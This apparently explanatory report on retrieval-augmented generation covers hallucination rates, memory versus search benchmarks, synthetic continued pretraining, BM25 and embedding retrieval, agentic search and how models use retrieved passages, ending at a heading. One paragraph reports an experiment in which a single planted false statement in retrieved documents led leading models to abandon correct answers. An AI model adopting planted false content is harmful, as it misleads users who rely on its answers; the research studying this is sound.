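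A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little and declines almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an earlier list, at 1%. Models with very different hallucination rates can also be wrong equally often. At the launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Fable 5.1 is now wrong on the same share, although its hallucination rate is far higher.

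These differences matter when a developer adds retrieval. Carbon doesn't fully answer more than a third of the questions, and on those, retrieved documents can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Fable 5.1 answers nearly every question, so a system that searched only when the model gave no answer would leave most of the model's errors uncorrected.

### Differences between fields

Different models led in different fields at the launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

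Newer models outperform all of these, so the rankings are no longer useful for choosing a model. But they show that a model can score well overall and still be weak in the field a user cares about.

The published scores don't show whether models know more law than medicine. Jackson and colleagues scaled them separately within each field, from the worst model to the best, so they only rank models against each other. Even unscaled scores would partly depend on how difficult each field's questions were. The 600 questions published at the launch can't settle the matter either, because the researchers consider that sample too small for conclusions about a single field.

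### Memory and search in FACTS

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for 15 models on separate tests of recall and search. The recall test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions that models answer closed-book. In FACTS Search, every model answers 1,884 questions using the same web search tool. The table gives six of the results.

| Model | Memory: right | Memory: declined | Search: right | Search: declined |
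|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 7.9% | 75.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

Claude 4.5 Opus scores 43 points higher on the search test than on the memory test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores almost the same on both. The two tests use different questions, so these differences reflect how hard each set is as well as the benefit of search.

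Each memory question asks for a single fact stated in Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that interest many users, chose the less common topics, and kept only questions that five open models had all missed closed-book.

The search questions usually take several steps. For example, to find the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug designation to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978, a model must first identify the drug, then look up its designation. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. For some groups of questions, they also removed those that an earlier Gemini model could answer with search, which makes search look less useful than it would on ordinary questions.

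Measuring the benefit of search requires asking the same questions with and without it. Cheng and colleagues did this for one group of two-step questions while building the test. The Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, but these were older models, and the comparison came before the final round of filtering.

Comparing models within each test is safer than comparing scores across tests. The 15 models scored between 16% and 76% from memory and between 60% and 84% with search. GPT-5 mini, which declined two-thirds of the memory questions, came within ten points of GPT-5 when both could search. This suggests that search makes up for much of what a small model doesn't know, although the mix of questions could also have narrowed the range.

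### Turning documents into training text

Besides letting a model search for specialist material, a developer can continue its pretraining on documents from the field. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. But a specialist collection is small and usually states each fact once or twice, whereas the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed to see a fact many times, in varied wording.

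Synthetic continued pretraining deals with this by having a language model write a much larger body of text from the original documents. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes one method, called EntiGraph:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. It takes these entities two or three at a time and writes a new text about how they are related in the document.
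3. The developer trains the target model on all the new texts, mixed with some general text so that it keeps its other abilities.

For instance, the first step might list ceftriaxone, body weight, cephalosporin allergy and gentamicin from a hospital's gonorrhoea protocol. One new text would then explain how weight changes the ceftriaxone dose, and another why an allergic patient needs gentamicin. Each rule would appear many times, in different words and next to different facts.

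Yang tested EntiGraph with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, on multiple-choice questions about a collection of long articles and stories. EntiGraph raised the model's closed-book accuracy from about 39% to 56%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on the original documents alone did not help.

Retrieval did somewhat better than the extra training. Without that training, the same model answered about 60% correctly when a retriever searched the collection, so training improved accuracy by about four-fifths as much as retrieval did. Using both raised accuracy by only about another two points. The retrieved passages evidently contained most of what the model had learned from training.

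### Letting the model choose how to study

Active Reading goes further by letting the model decide how to rewrite each document. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had the model do this in two stages:

1. The model reads a document and proposes several ways to study it. For a historical period it might suggest a timeline, and for a technical concept a comparison with something familiar.
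2. The model applies each of these strategies to the document separately, which produces a set of very different training texts.

In one version of the method, the prompt also describes the kind of test the model will face, such as a trivia competition or questions for a financial analyst. The model first writes questions that might appear on such a test, then writes a plan to study for them.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words of this material and compared the result with simpler methods. One test, SimpleWikiQA, has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia. The other, FinanceBench, covers companies' financial disclosures, and some of its questions only require finding a figure or statement. The last two rows of the table show how models performed with the correct document in the prompt.

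| Method | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Repeating the documents | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% | 18% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% | 17% |
| Active Reading, general | 63% | 66% | 27% |
| Active Reading, told the kind of test | 66% | 61% | 25% |
| Correct document, untrained 8B model | 66% | 85% | 44% |
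| Correct document, 70B model | 91% | 92% | 57% |

On SimpleWikiQA, training with Active Reading did as well as giving the correct document to the 8B model without that training. But that 8B model was poor at using documents because it had never been trained to follow instructions. A larger model with instruction training answered 91% of questions correctly when given the same documents. When Lin and colleagues trained a 70B model with Active Reading, it reached 77% from memory, which suggests that recall still falls well short of what a good model can do with the correct document.

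The gap was larger on FinanceBench. A model trained with Active Reading scored 19 points lower than one given the document on questions that only required finding information, and 18 points lower on the whole set. Many of the other questions require calculation or reasoning from several figures, which may be easier when the figures are in the prompt.

Lin and colleagues did not test a retriever, but they say that good retrieval systems come close to the supplied-document scores on these tests. If so, retrieval would still have a clear advantage on FinanceBench. The advantage would be smaller on a collection that is harder to search.

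It is clear how much Active Reading helped, but less clear why. The generated questions and answers taught the model less even though they covered slightly more of the facts in the test, so missing facts don't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues think the reason is variety, since the texts from Active Reading shared fewer phrases with each other. They left EntiGraph out of the comparison because it had done worse than generated questions and answers in its developers' own tests, although it generalised better. These results therefore don't show how much better Active Reading is than EntiGraph.

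The scores also count only correct answers. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. A model that has learned two-thirds of a collection may answer confidently about the other third, and accuracy alone would not show this.

### Training on a larger collection

In their first experiments, Lin and colleagues used only the Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, about 0.1% of the encyclopedia. Accuracy fell substantially when they added four and then sixteen times as many other articles, even though the total was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. A real specialist collection resembles the larger set, because nobody knows in advance which documents users will ask about.

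Two changes to the training recovered the lost accuracy. The researchers raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They also mixed in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text. They added this text to protect the model's general abilities, but it also improved recall of the studied articles, and they could not explain why.

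The model's accuracy was low, but its errors looked plausible. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the award in another year and whose name appeared in the same article. An error like this is hard for a user to notice, and the equivalent in a drug protocol would be giving the dose for a different infection.

Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all six million Wikipedia articles, generating a trillion tokens (small pieces of text). They then trained an 8B model on this material and an equal amount of ordinary text, making four passes through the mix. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA, the full set from which SimpleWikiQA comes, rose from 7% to 24%. Llama 3.1 405B, which is 50 times larger, scored 17%.

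The result is impressive for a small model, but far below the 66% the model reached when it was trained on only the relevant articles. Wikipedia doesn't answer some SimpleQA questions, but that explains only part of the drop. This kind of training therefore seems better suited to a hospital's few hundred protocols than to the whole medical literature, at least for a model of this size.

Even for a small collection, training has disadvantages that accuracy scores don't measure. If the hospital changes a dose, it can immediately replace the page in a search index, whereas a trained model has to learn the new dose and stop giving the old one. A trained model also doesn't give the doctor a passage to check. But it doesn't need a search index or long prompts, so it can answer faster and with less memory.

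### Medical training compared with retrieval

The experiments with EntiGraph and Active Reading used documents chosen because they contained the answers. A developer may instead have to choose between a model already trained on a whole field and a general model with retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared these options using Gemma 3 4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and MedGemma 4B, a version Google trained further on medical text and images.

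Both models answered 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without three added passages. The passages came from a collection of explanations written for other medical exam questions. Only the passages and the wording needed to introduce them differed between the two conditions.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
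| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either model, though it may still have had an effect. For Gemma 3, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three and a half.

The small net changes also hide a great many individual ones.

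| Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding retrieval to Gemma 3 | 156 | 145 | +11 |
| Adding retrieval to MedGemma | 124 | 148 | −24 |
| Replacing Gemma 3 with MedGemma | 231 | 144 | +87 |

Retrieval corrected 23% of Gemma 3's wrong answers but spoiled 25% of its correct ones. For MedGemma, the rates were 21% and 22%. The break-even accuracy, above which retrieval does more harm than good, is therefore just under 50% for both models, compared with 73–80% in Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' experiment on general-knowledge questions. Most of that difference arises because retrieval spoiled correct answers three to four times as often here. The models gave nearly the same answers when Buskila repeated a question, so random variation explains few of these changes.

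Medical training also introduced errors. MedGemma missed 144 questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, almost as many as retrieval changed from right to wrong. MedGemma still scored higher overall because it corrected a much larger number of Gemma 3's errors.

Buskila suggests several reasons why retrieval had so little effect. Many of the questions describe a patient and ask for the best next step, so a passage about the disease may not settle the answer. A 4B model may also be poor at using three passages while working through a case. MedGemma may already have been able to recall most of what the passages contained. The collection was also a weak source, since it held exam explanations rather than clinical guidelines. Better documents or a larger model could change the result.

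The comparison may also overstate the benefit of medical training. MedGemma is more likely than a general model to have been trained on exam questions, so some of its advantage could come from familiarity with the format.

Differences in the documents searched probably explain much of the contrast with Yang's results, in which retrieval raised accuracy by about 20 points and still helped a little after training. Yang's retriever searched the articles and stories that the questions were about, while Buskila's searched explanations of other questions. A passage from those explanations could closely match a patient's symptoms without helping the model choose between the four options.

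## Finding the right passage

Search software measures how similar a passage is to a query, but the most similar passages may not contain the answer. For hard specialist questions, a single search often misses most of the evidence.

Models that search repeatedly and rewrite their queries find much more. In May 2026, one such system retrieved about 95% of the documents that supported the answers to a set of very hard questions, but the model looked at only 74% of those documents.

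### Choosing and splitting the documents

A retriever can't find an answer that its corpus doesn't contain. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) searched four collections to help answer medical questions: PubMed abstracts, textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions with doctors' replies. The choice of collection made little difference for most sets of questions. The main exception was a set of 80 expert questions about PubMed literature. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers when using the PubMed abstracts, 22 without retrieval, and between 20 and 22 with the other collections.

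The next step is to split the documents into passages. Short passages can separate a dose from its footnote, while long ones mix subjects and fill up the prompt. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) split 11 US preventive care guidelines into 1,024-token passages, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 100 tokens. The overlap makes it less likely that a split cuts a sentence off from its context.

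Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 35% of 59 questions about the guidelines closed-book, 54% with the whole document in the prompt, and 71% with three retrieved passages. Two other small models also did better with passages than with whole documents. Larger models handle long prompts better, so they may gain less from splitting documents into passages.

### Matching words and matching meaning

Once the documents are in pieces, software builds an index. For word matching, the index lists the passages that contain each word. The standard scoring formula, BM25, adds up a score for every query word that appears in a passage:

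score = sum of *w* × *f* / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *M*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *M* is the average passage length in the corpus. The weight *w* is higher for rarer words. A simple version is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all passages to those that contain the word. In a corpus of 100,000 passages, a word found in 100 of them has a weight of 6.9, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A rare word such as "ceftriaxone" therefore counts for much more than a common one such as "patient".

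The developer chooses *k*₁, which controls how much repetition counts, and *b*, which controls the penalty for length. If *k*₁ is 0.9 and the passage has average length, one mention of a word contributes 53% of the word's full weight, five mentions contribute 85% and ten contribute 92%. At *b* = 0 there is no length penalty, and at *b* = 1 a passage twice as long needs twice as many mentions for the same score.

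Embedding search is designed to match meaning instead. A trained model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and later does the same with the query. The retriever treats the two embeddings as arrows and compares them by cosine similarity. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a query at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

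Embedding models are trained to place texts with related meanings close together, so a query about kidney failure can match a passage about renal insufficiency. BM25 would miss that match, but it is good at finding exact terms, such as a case name or a software version, which an embedding may not distinguish from similar terms.

### Combining two rankings

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. BM25 scores can be far above 1, the maximum for cosine similarity, so adding the two would give BM25 too much influence. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only each document's position in the two lists. *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher, 2009) defines a document's score as the sum of 1 / (60 + rank) over the lists.

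The table shows how this might work for the ceftriaxone question, with invented ranks.

| Document | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Sum | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline from 2010 | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 | 2 |
| Current CDC dosing page | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.03252 | 1 |
| WHO recommendations | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.03200 | 3 |

The current page comes first because it ranks well in both lists. Its date doesn't affect the ranking, so the 2010 guideline would have come first if both searches had put it at the top.

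Reciprocal rank fusion combines several rankings by giving each document a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each one and adding the scores. The 60 keeps a single first place from deciding the result. A document in tenth place gets 87% as much credit as one in first, whereas without the 60 it would get 10%. Cormack and colleagues found that the exact number mattered little, and that the fused ranking usually beat the best of the rankings it combined.

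Fusion can also make a good search worse. Sivakumar and colleagues tested BM25, three embedding models, and equal mixtures of BM25 and embedding search, measuring how often the top three passages contained the answer to a guideline question.

| Embedding model | BM25 alone | Both | Embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41% | 54% | 58% |
| NV-EmbedQA-E5-v5 | 41% | 54% | 41% |
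| MedCPT | 41% | 34% | 31% |

Fusion helped most with NV-EmbedQA. Alone, NV-EmbedQA did as well as BM25, but it evidently found the answers to different questions. With MedCPT, fusion did worse than BM25 alone, even though MedCPT's developers trained it on searches of medical literature. Each question counts for 1.7 points here, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A reranker may then reorder the best results. It processes the question and each passage together, so it can distinguish a passage about ceftriaxone for meningitis from one about ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea. Doing this for millions of passages would take too long, so a reranker usually scores only those the first search found. Finally, the software keeps only the top *k* passages.

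### Measuring a search

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, start from a list of statements that a good answer must include. A passage is relevant if it at least partly supports one of them. They then use three measures:

- Precision at *k* is the share of the top *k* passages that are relevant.
- Miss rate at *k* is the share of questions with no relevant passage in the top *k*.
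- Coverage at *k* is the share of required statements that at least one of the top *k* passages supports.

Suppose a system retrieves four passages for each of two questions. The first is how to treat gonorrhoea in a 160 kg patient, and the answer must name ceftriaxone, give the 1 g dose and specify a single injection. Two of the passages are relevant, but both name only the drug. The second is what to give a patient with a cephalosporin allergy, and the answer must name gentamicin and azithromycin. None of its passages is relevant.

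Precision at 4 is 2/8, or 25%. The miss rate is 1/2, or 50%, and coverage is 1/5, or 20%. If one of the two relevant passages had given the dose instead of repeating the drug's name, coverage would have doubled while precision stayed the same. Precision alone therefore doesn't measure whether relevant passages repeat the same information.

Retrieving more passages (a larger *k*) cannot worsen the miss rate or coverage, but it usually lowers precision because the best matches come first. In Kim and colleagues' study, medical experts judged only 22% of the passages relevant when *k* was 16.

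### Why specialist questions are hard to search for

A description of a patient may share few words with the passage that explains the problem. For example, a doctor might ask about nosebleeds in a 62-year-old who takes warfarin and has just started an antibiotic. The useful passage may discuss a liver enzyme and clotting times without mentioning nosebleeds or age. A passage about common causes of nosebleeds would be less helpful, even though it would match the question more closely.

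Specialists also have several names for the same thing. A lawyer may search for "landlord" when the statute uses "lessor", and medical texts use many abbreviations. Sivakumar and colleagues expanded abbreviations such as AAA (abdominal aortic aneurysm) before comparing passages with the reference answers.

Some questions can't be fully answered from a single document. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test of such questions, which have about six supporting documents on average. When they used the full question as the query, BM25 found 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results and 14% in its top thousand. The best embedding model found 14.5% in its top five and 77% in its top thousand.

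Counting questions are harder still. To count the French drug opinions that found no improvement over existing treatments, a system has to check every opinion. If 300 qualify and the prompt holds ten passages, even a perfect ranking can't supply the count. The system needs a database, or a program that goes through the documents one by one.

### The limits of a single embedding

Some searches are impossible for embeddings of a given size. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a corpus of *n* documents and ask how many numbers, or dimensions, an embedding needs if every possible set of *k* documents is to be the top result for some query. They also require each document in the set to score at least 2*γ* above every document outside it. The proof has three steps:

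1. Take two different sets. Each contains a document that the other lacks, so the query for one set must rank those two documents in the opposite order from the query for the other. Because of the required gap in scores, the two queries must be at least 2*γ* apart.
2. All query embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. A sphere in *d* dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d* points that far apart.
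3. The number of possible sets therefore can't exceed (1 + 1/*γ*)^*d*.

Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of sets of *k* documents, this gives

*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/*γ*)

With a million documents and *γ* = 0.1, the minimum is 52 dimensions for sets of ten, 425 for sets of a hundred and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Embeddings for searching the whole web usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

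The theorem therefore does little to limit a system that retrieves ten passages. It matters more for questions with hundreds of relevant documents, though even then users would ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. The number of dimensions needed is also higher than the theoretical minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, without any text, they needed more than 18 dimensions to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, although the formula gives only 4.

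A test called LIMIT has 50,000 documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?" Two documents answer each query, and all the correct documents come from the same group of 46. The queries cover nearly every possible pair from that group.

Embedding models had difficulty placing even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. Even when the corpus contained only 46 documents, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two.

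These failures evidently occur because current embedding models make poor use of the dimensions they have, at least for arbitrary combinations like these. The theorem doesn't explain them, since Weller and colleagues could fit all the answers for the 46 documents into 12 dimensions by adjusting the embeddings directly, and the models they tested had at least 1,024. Unfamiliar text wasn't the whole problem either, because training a model on similar examples barely helped.

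Other kinds of retriever did better:

- BM25 was nearly perfect, because it in effect has a separate dimension for every word. But when the researchers replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, its score fell by almost 90%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.
- A multi-vector model, which stores an embedding for each token instead of one for the whole document, scored far higher than the single-embedding models but didn't solve the test.
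- Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a reranker, read all 46 documents and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. It could not do this with a corpus of millions.

### Searching more than once

A model with a search tool can write a short query, read the results and use them to write the next query. This suits multi-step questions like the one in FACTS about a drug's orphan designation.

BrowseComp-Plus tests retrieval with 830 questions and a fixed corpus of 100,195 web documents. Human annotators confirmed that the corpus contains the evidence for each question, and Chen and colleagues added pages on related subjects to make the search harder. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. Because every model searched the same corpus, the researchers could change the retriever and keep everything else the same.

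| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3 embeddings | Searches per question (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 35% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 36% | 10 |
| o3 | 49% | 63% | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 70% | 22 |

BM25 found far more of the supporting documents when GPT-5 rewrote the query. With the full question as the query, its top 100 results contained 5% of them. GPT-5 found 62% by running about 23 BM25 searches per question, which together returned at most about 116 documents.

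More searching often helps, but the quality of the queries matters too. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its searches per question rose from 2 to 24 and its accuracy with embeddings from 13% to 35%. But in *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash ran nearly twice as many web searches as GPT-5 on questions about scientific papers and identified the right paper about half as often.

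Hu and colleagues also compared retrievers on a fixed collection of 200,000 papers. With ten results per search, the open research agent DR Tulu identified the right paper for 81% of questions using BM25, compared with 63% and 49% using two embedding models. DR Tulu tended to search with strings of keywords, which suit BM25. On open-ended requests for relevant literature, one of the embedding models did slightly better than BM25.

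Poor settings may also explain BM25's weak results on BrowseComp-Plus. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, raised *k*₁ from 0.9 to 25 and *b* from 0.4 to 1. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64% to 82%. The usual settings are meant for short passages, where one mention of a word is already good evidence of relevance. With the new settings, ten mentions in a document of average length count over seven times as much as one, instead of less than twice as much. Splitting the documents into passages also helps. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that BM25 usually beat embeddings on a corpus of passages.

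Hsu and colleagues also changed how the model uses search results. Each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents but shows the model excerpts from only the first five. The model can then look further down the list or open a document. With this system and BM25, GPT-5 answered 75% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 73% it had achieved with embeddings in Chen and colleagues' set-up under the same grading. GPT-5.5 reached 83%.

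This shows that much of the earlier gap came from fixable choices. It doesn't show that BM25 is better than embeddings, because Hsu and colleagues didn't test embeddings in their new system. They also chose the BM25 settings using 100 of the benchmark's own questions.

Better retrievers still help. LightOn (2026), which develops search models, reached 87.6% on BrowseComp-Plus with a small multi-vector model. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query. With it, the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 68% of questions correctly, up from 34% with BM25.

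In Hsu and colleagues' system, the main obstacle became the model's choices about what to search for and read. GPT-5.5's searches retrieved 95% of the supporting documents, but the model saw excerpts from only 74% and opened or cited 59%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 70% of the questions correctly, 13 percentage points fewer than GPT-5.5. On questions that only GPT-5.5 answered correctly, Opus often kept researching an unlikely candidate, while GPT-5.5 went back to the clues in the question.

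### Telling search failures from reading failures

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, the developer needs to know whether to improve the search or the model that reads the results. In RAG-X, a method from Sivakumar and colleagues, software compares words and meanings to check whether any retrieved passage contains the reference answer, and another language model judges whether the model's answer follows the passages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the best retriever on the 59 guideline questions.

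| | Model's answer follows the passages | Model's answer doesn't follow them |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the reference answer | "Effective use": 49% | "Information blindness": 8.5% |
| Passages don't contain it | "Lucky guess": 34% | "Correct rejection": 8.5% |

The search failed on 25 questions. On the 34 where it succeeded, the model ignored the passages only five times, so improving the search seems likely to help more than improving how the model uses the passages.

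The labels are misleading because neither check tests whether the model's answer is correct. "Effective use" and "lucky guess" together make up 83% of the answers, but only 71% were correct, so at least seven answers in those two groups must have been wrong. Some "lucky guesses" may also have come from passages that contained the answer in wording the software didn't detect.

The model answered 42 questions correctly, but the software found the reference answer in the passages for only 34 questions. At least eight correct answers therefore came from the model's memory, from inference, or from passages that the software misjudged.

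A more direct test is to give the model the right documents. When Chen and colleagues did this on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% when it had to search with embeddings. The smaller Qwen3-32B rose from 10% to 83%. When it had to find the documents itself, it ran less than one search per question on average.

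## Reading the passage, and what happens when it is useless or wrong

A model usually answers correctly when its documents contain the answer. In a 2024 test built from difficult questions, five models correctly answered 71–86% of the questions whose documents contained the answer. When the documents contained too little information, the same models declined to answer at least half of the questions but answered another 15–40% wrongly.

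A false document can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In an experiment from October 2026, researchers planted one false statement in the documents and told leading models to trust the documents. The models gave the false answer to about a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. That share was about a tenth when the instructions let them rely on their own knowledge.

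### Four ways to go wrong

An ordinary RAG system has no separate step for deciding which source to believe. The model processes the instruction, the passages and the question as one text, and its answer depends on both that text and its weights. A passage that gives a dose of 500 mg makes "500 mg" a more probable answer, but what the model learned in training still affects the answer. This process can go wrong in four ways.

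| Failure | Example with the ceftriaxone question |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant passage | The prompt contains the current 500 mg dose, but the model answers 250 mg from memory |
| Being distracted by an irrelevant passage | The passage is about ceftriaxone for meningitis, and the model gives the meningitis dose |
| Answering without enough information | The passage covers only patients under 150 kg, and the model gives the same dose to a 160 kg patient |
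| Adopting a false statement | The model would have answered 500 mg, but switches to 250 mg because the passage comes from the 2010 guideline |

Better search can reduce the last three failures, but it does nothing for a model that ignores a good passage.

### Whether the documents contain enough

To tell reading errors from search errors, researchers need to know whether the retrieved documents contained the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the documents in a prompt sufficient if a reader could get a plausible and definite answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

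A passage can be closely related to a question and still not answer it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means and why it occurs matches the question well but doesn't name the laboratory.

Sufficient documents can also be wrong. The 2010 gonorrhoea guideline is sufficient for the ceftriaxone question but leads to the wrong dose. Joren and colleagues defined sufficiency this way so that software could judge it without the correct answer, which a working system would not have.

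Their judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to break the question into smaller ones, answer each from the documents, and then decide. It matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text.

The researchers also tested five models on these 115 examples, using the human labels. The documents were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

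| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 17% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

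Claude made two errors on the questions with sufficient documents and 19 on those without. A developer who tested it only with sufficient documents would have badly misjudged it. The models are old and the samples are small, so the ranking matters less than how much each model's error rate depended on the documents.

Models sometimes answered correctly even when their documents were insufficient, and the best ones did so 35–62% of the time on standard question sets. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from what the models had learned in training. In other cases the documents supplied a missing step, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly. A system that declined to answer whenever its documents were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

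### What extra documents do to abstention

Models decline to answer less often when they have documents. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Retrieval is partly meant to have this effect, since a model that has found the answer should give it, and the drop is harmful only when wrong answers replace abstentions.

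Joren and colleagues gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, the same questions from two sets with and without documents. Both sets include questions that require combining several facts. The results show what replaced the model's abstentions.

| Questions | Documents | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
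| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Documents reduced wrong answers on both sets. On MuSiQue, the share of right answers rose by 22 points, and most of that rise matched a fall in abstentions.

Rashtchian and Juan report a more alarming result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of all questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% wrongly when the documents were insufficient. The documents may have caused only part of the increase, because the second figure covers only the questions for which they were insufficient, and those questions are probably harder.

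### Why a model ignores a good passage

Even when the retrieved documents contained enough information to answer the question, the model sometimes made errors because it failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In other cases, it contradicted the passage. Researchers have tried to trace such errors to particular parts of the network.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers at every position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, including those in the retrieved passages. Feed-forward layers then transform the numbers at each position separately, and earlier research had linked these layers to stored facts.

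Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama 2 7B using answers in which people had marked any statements the documents did not support. They measured each attention head's use of the documents by how closely the text being written resembled the parts the head attended to. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction of the next word. In answers with unsupported statements, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads used the documents less, and the later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more.

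Many of the attention heads most associated with errors were "copying heads", which carry information from one position to another. Disturbing these heads, or amplifying the feed-forward layers linked to errors, reduced the model's ability to predict truthful answers more than doing the same to other components. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model usually attended to the right text but lost the information while writing, because the later layers added too much from memory.

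Later work suggests that this division is too simple. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports experiments in which heads that favoured the documents and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the conflict between the two sources changed slightly. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed models' internal activity directly and found it easier to make them copy from the prompt than to restore recall from memory. If ordinary prompting works the same way, a misleading passage may be easier to introduce than to counteract.

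### Irrelevant passages

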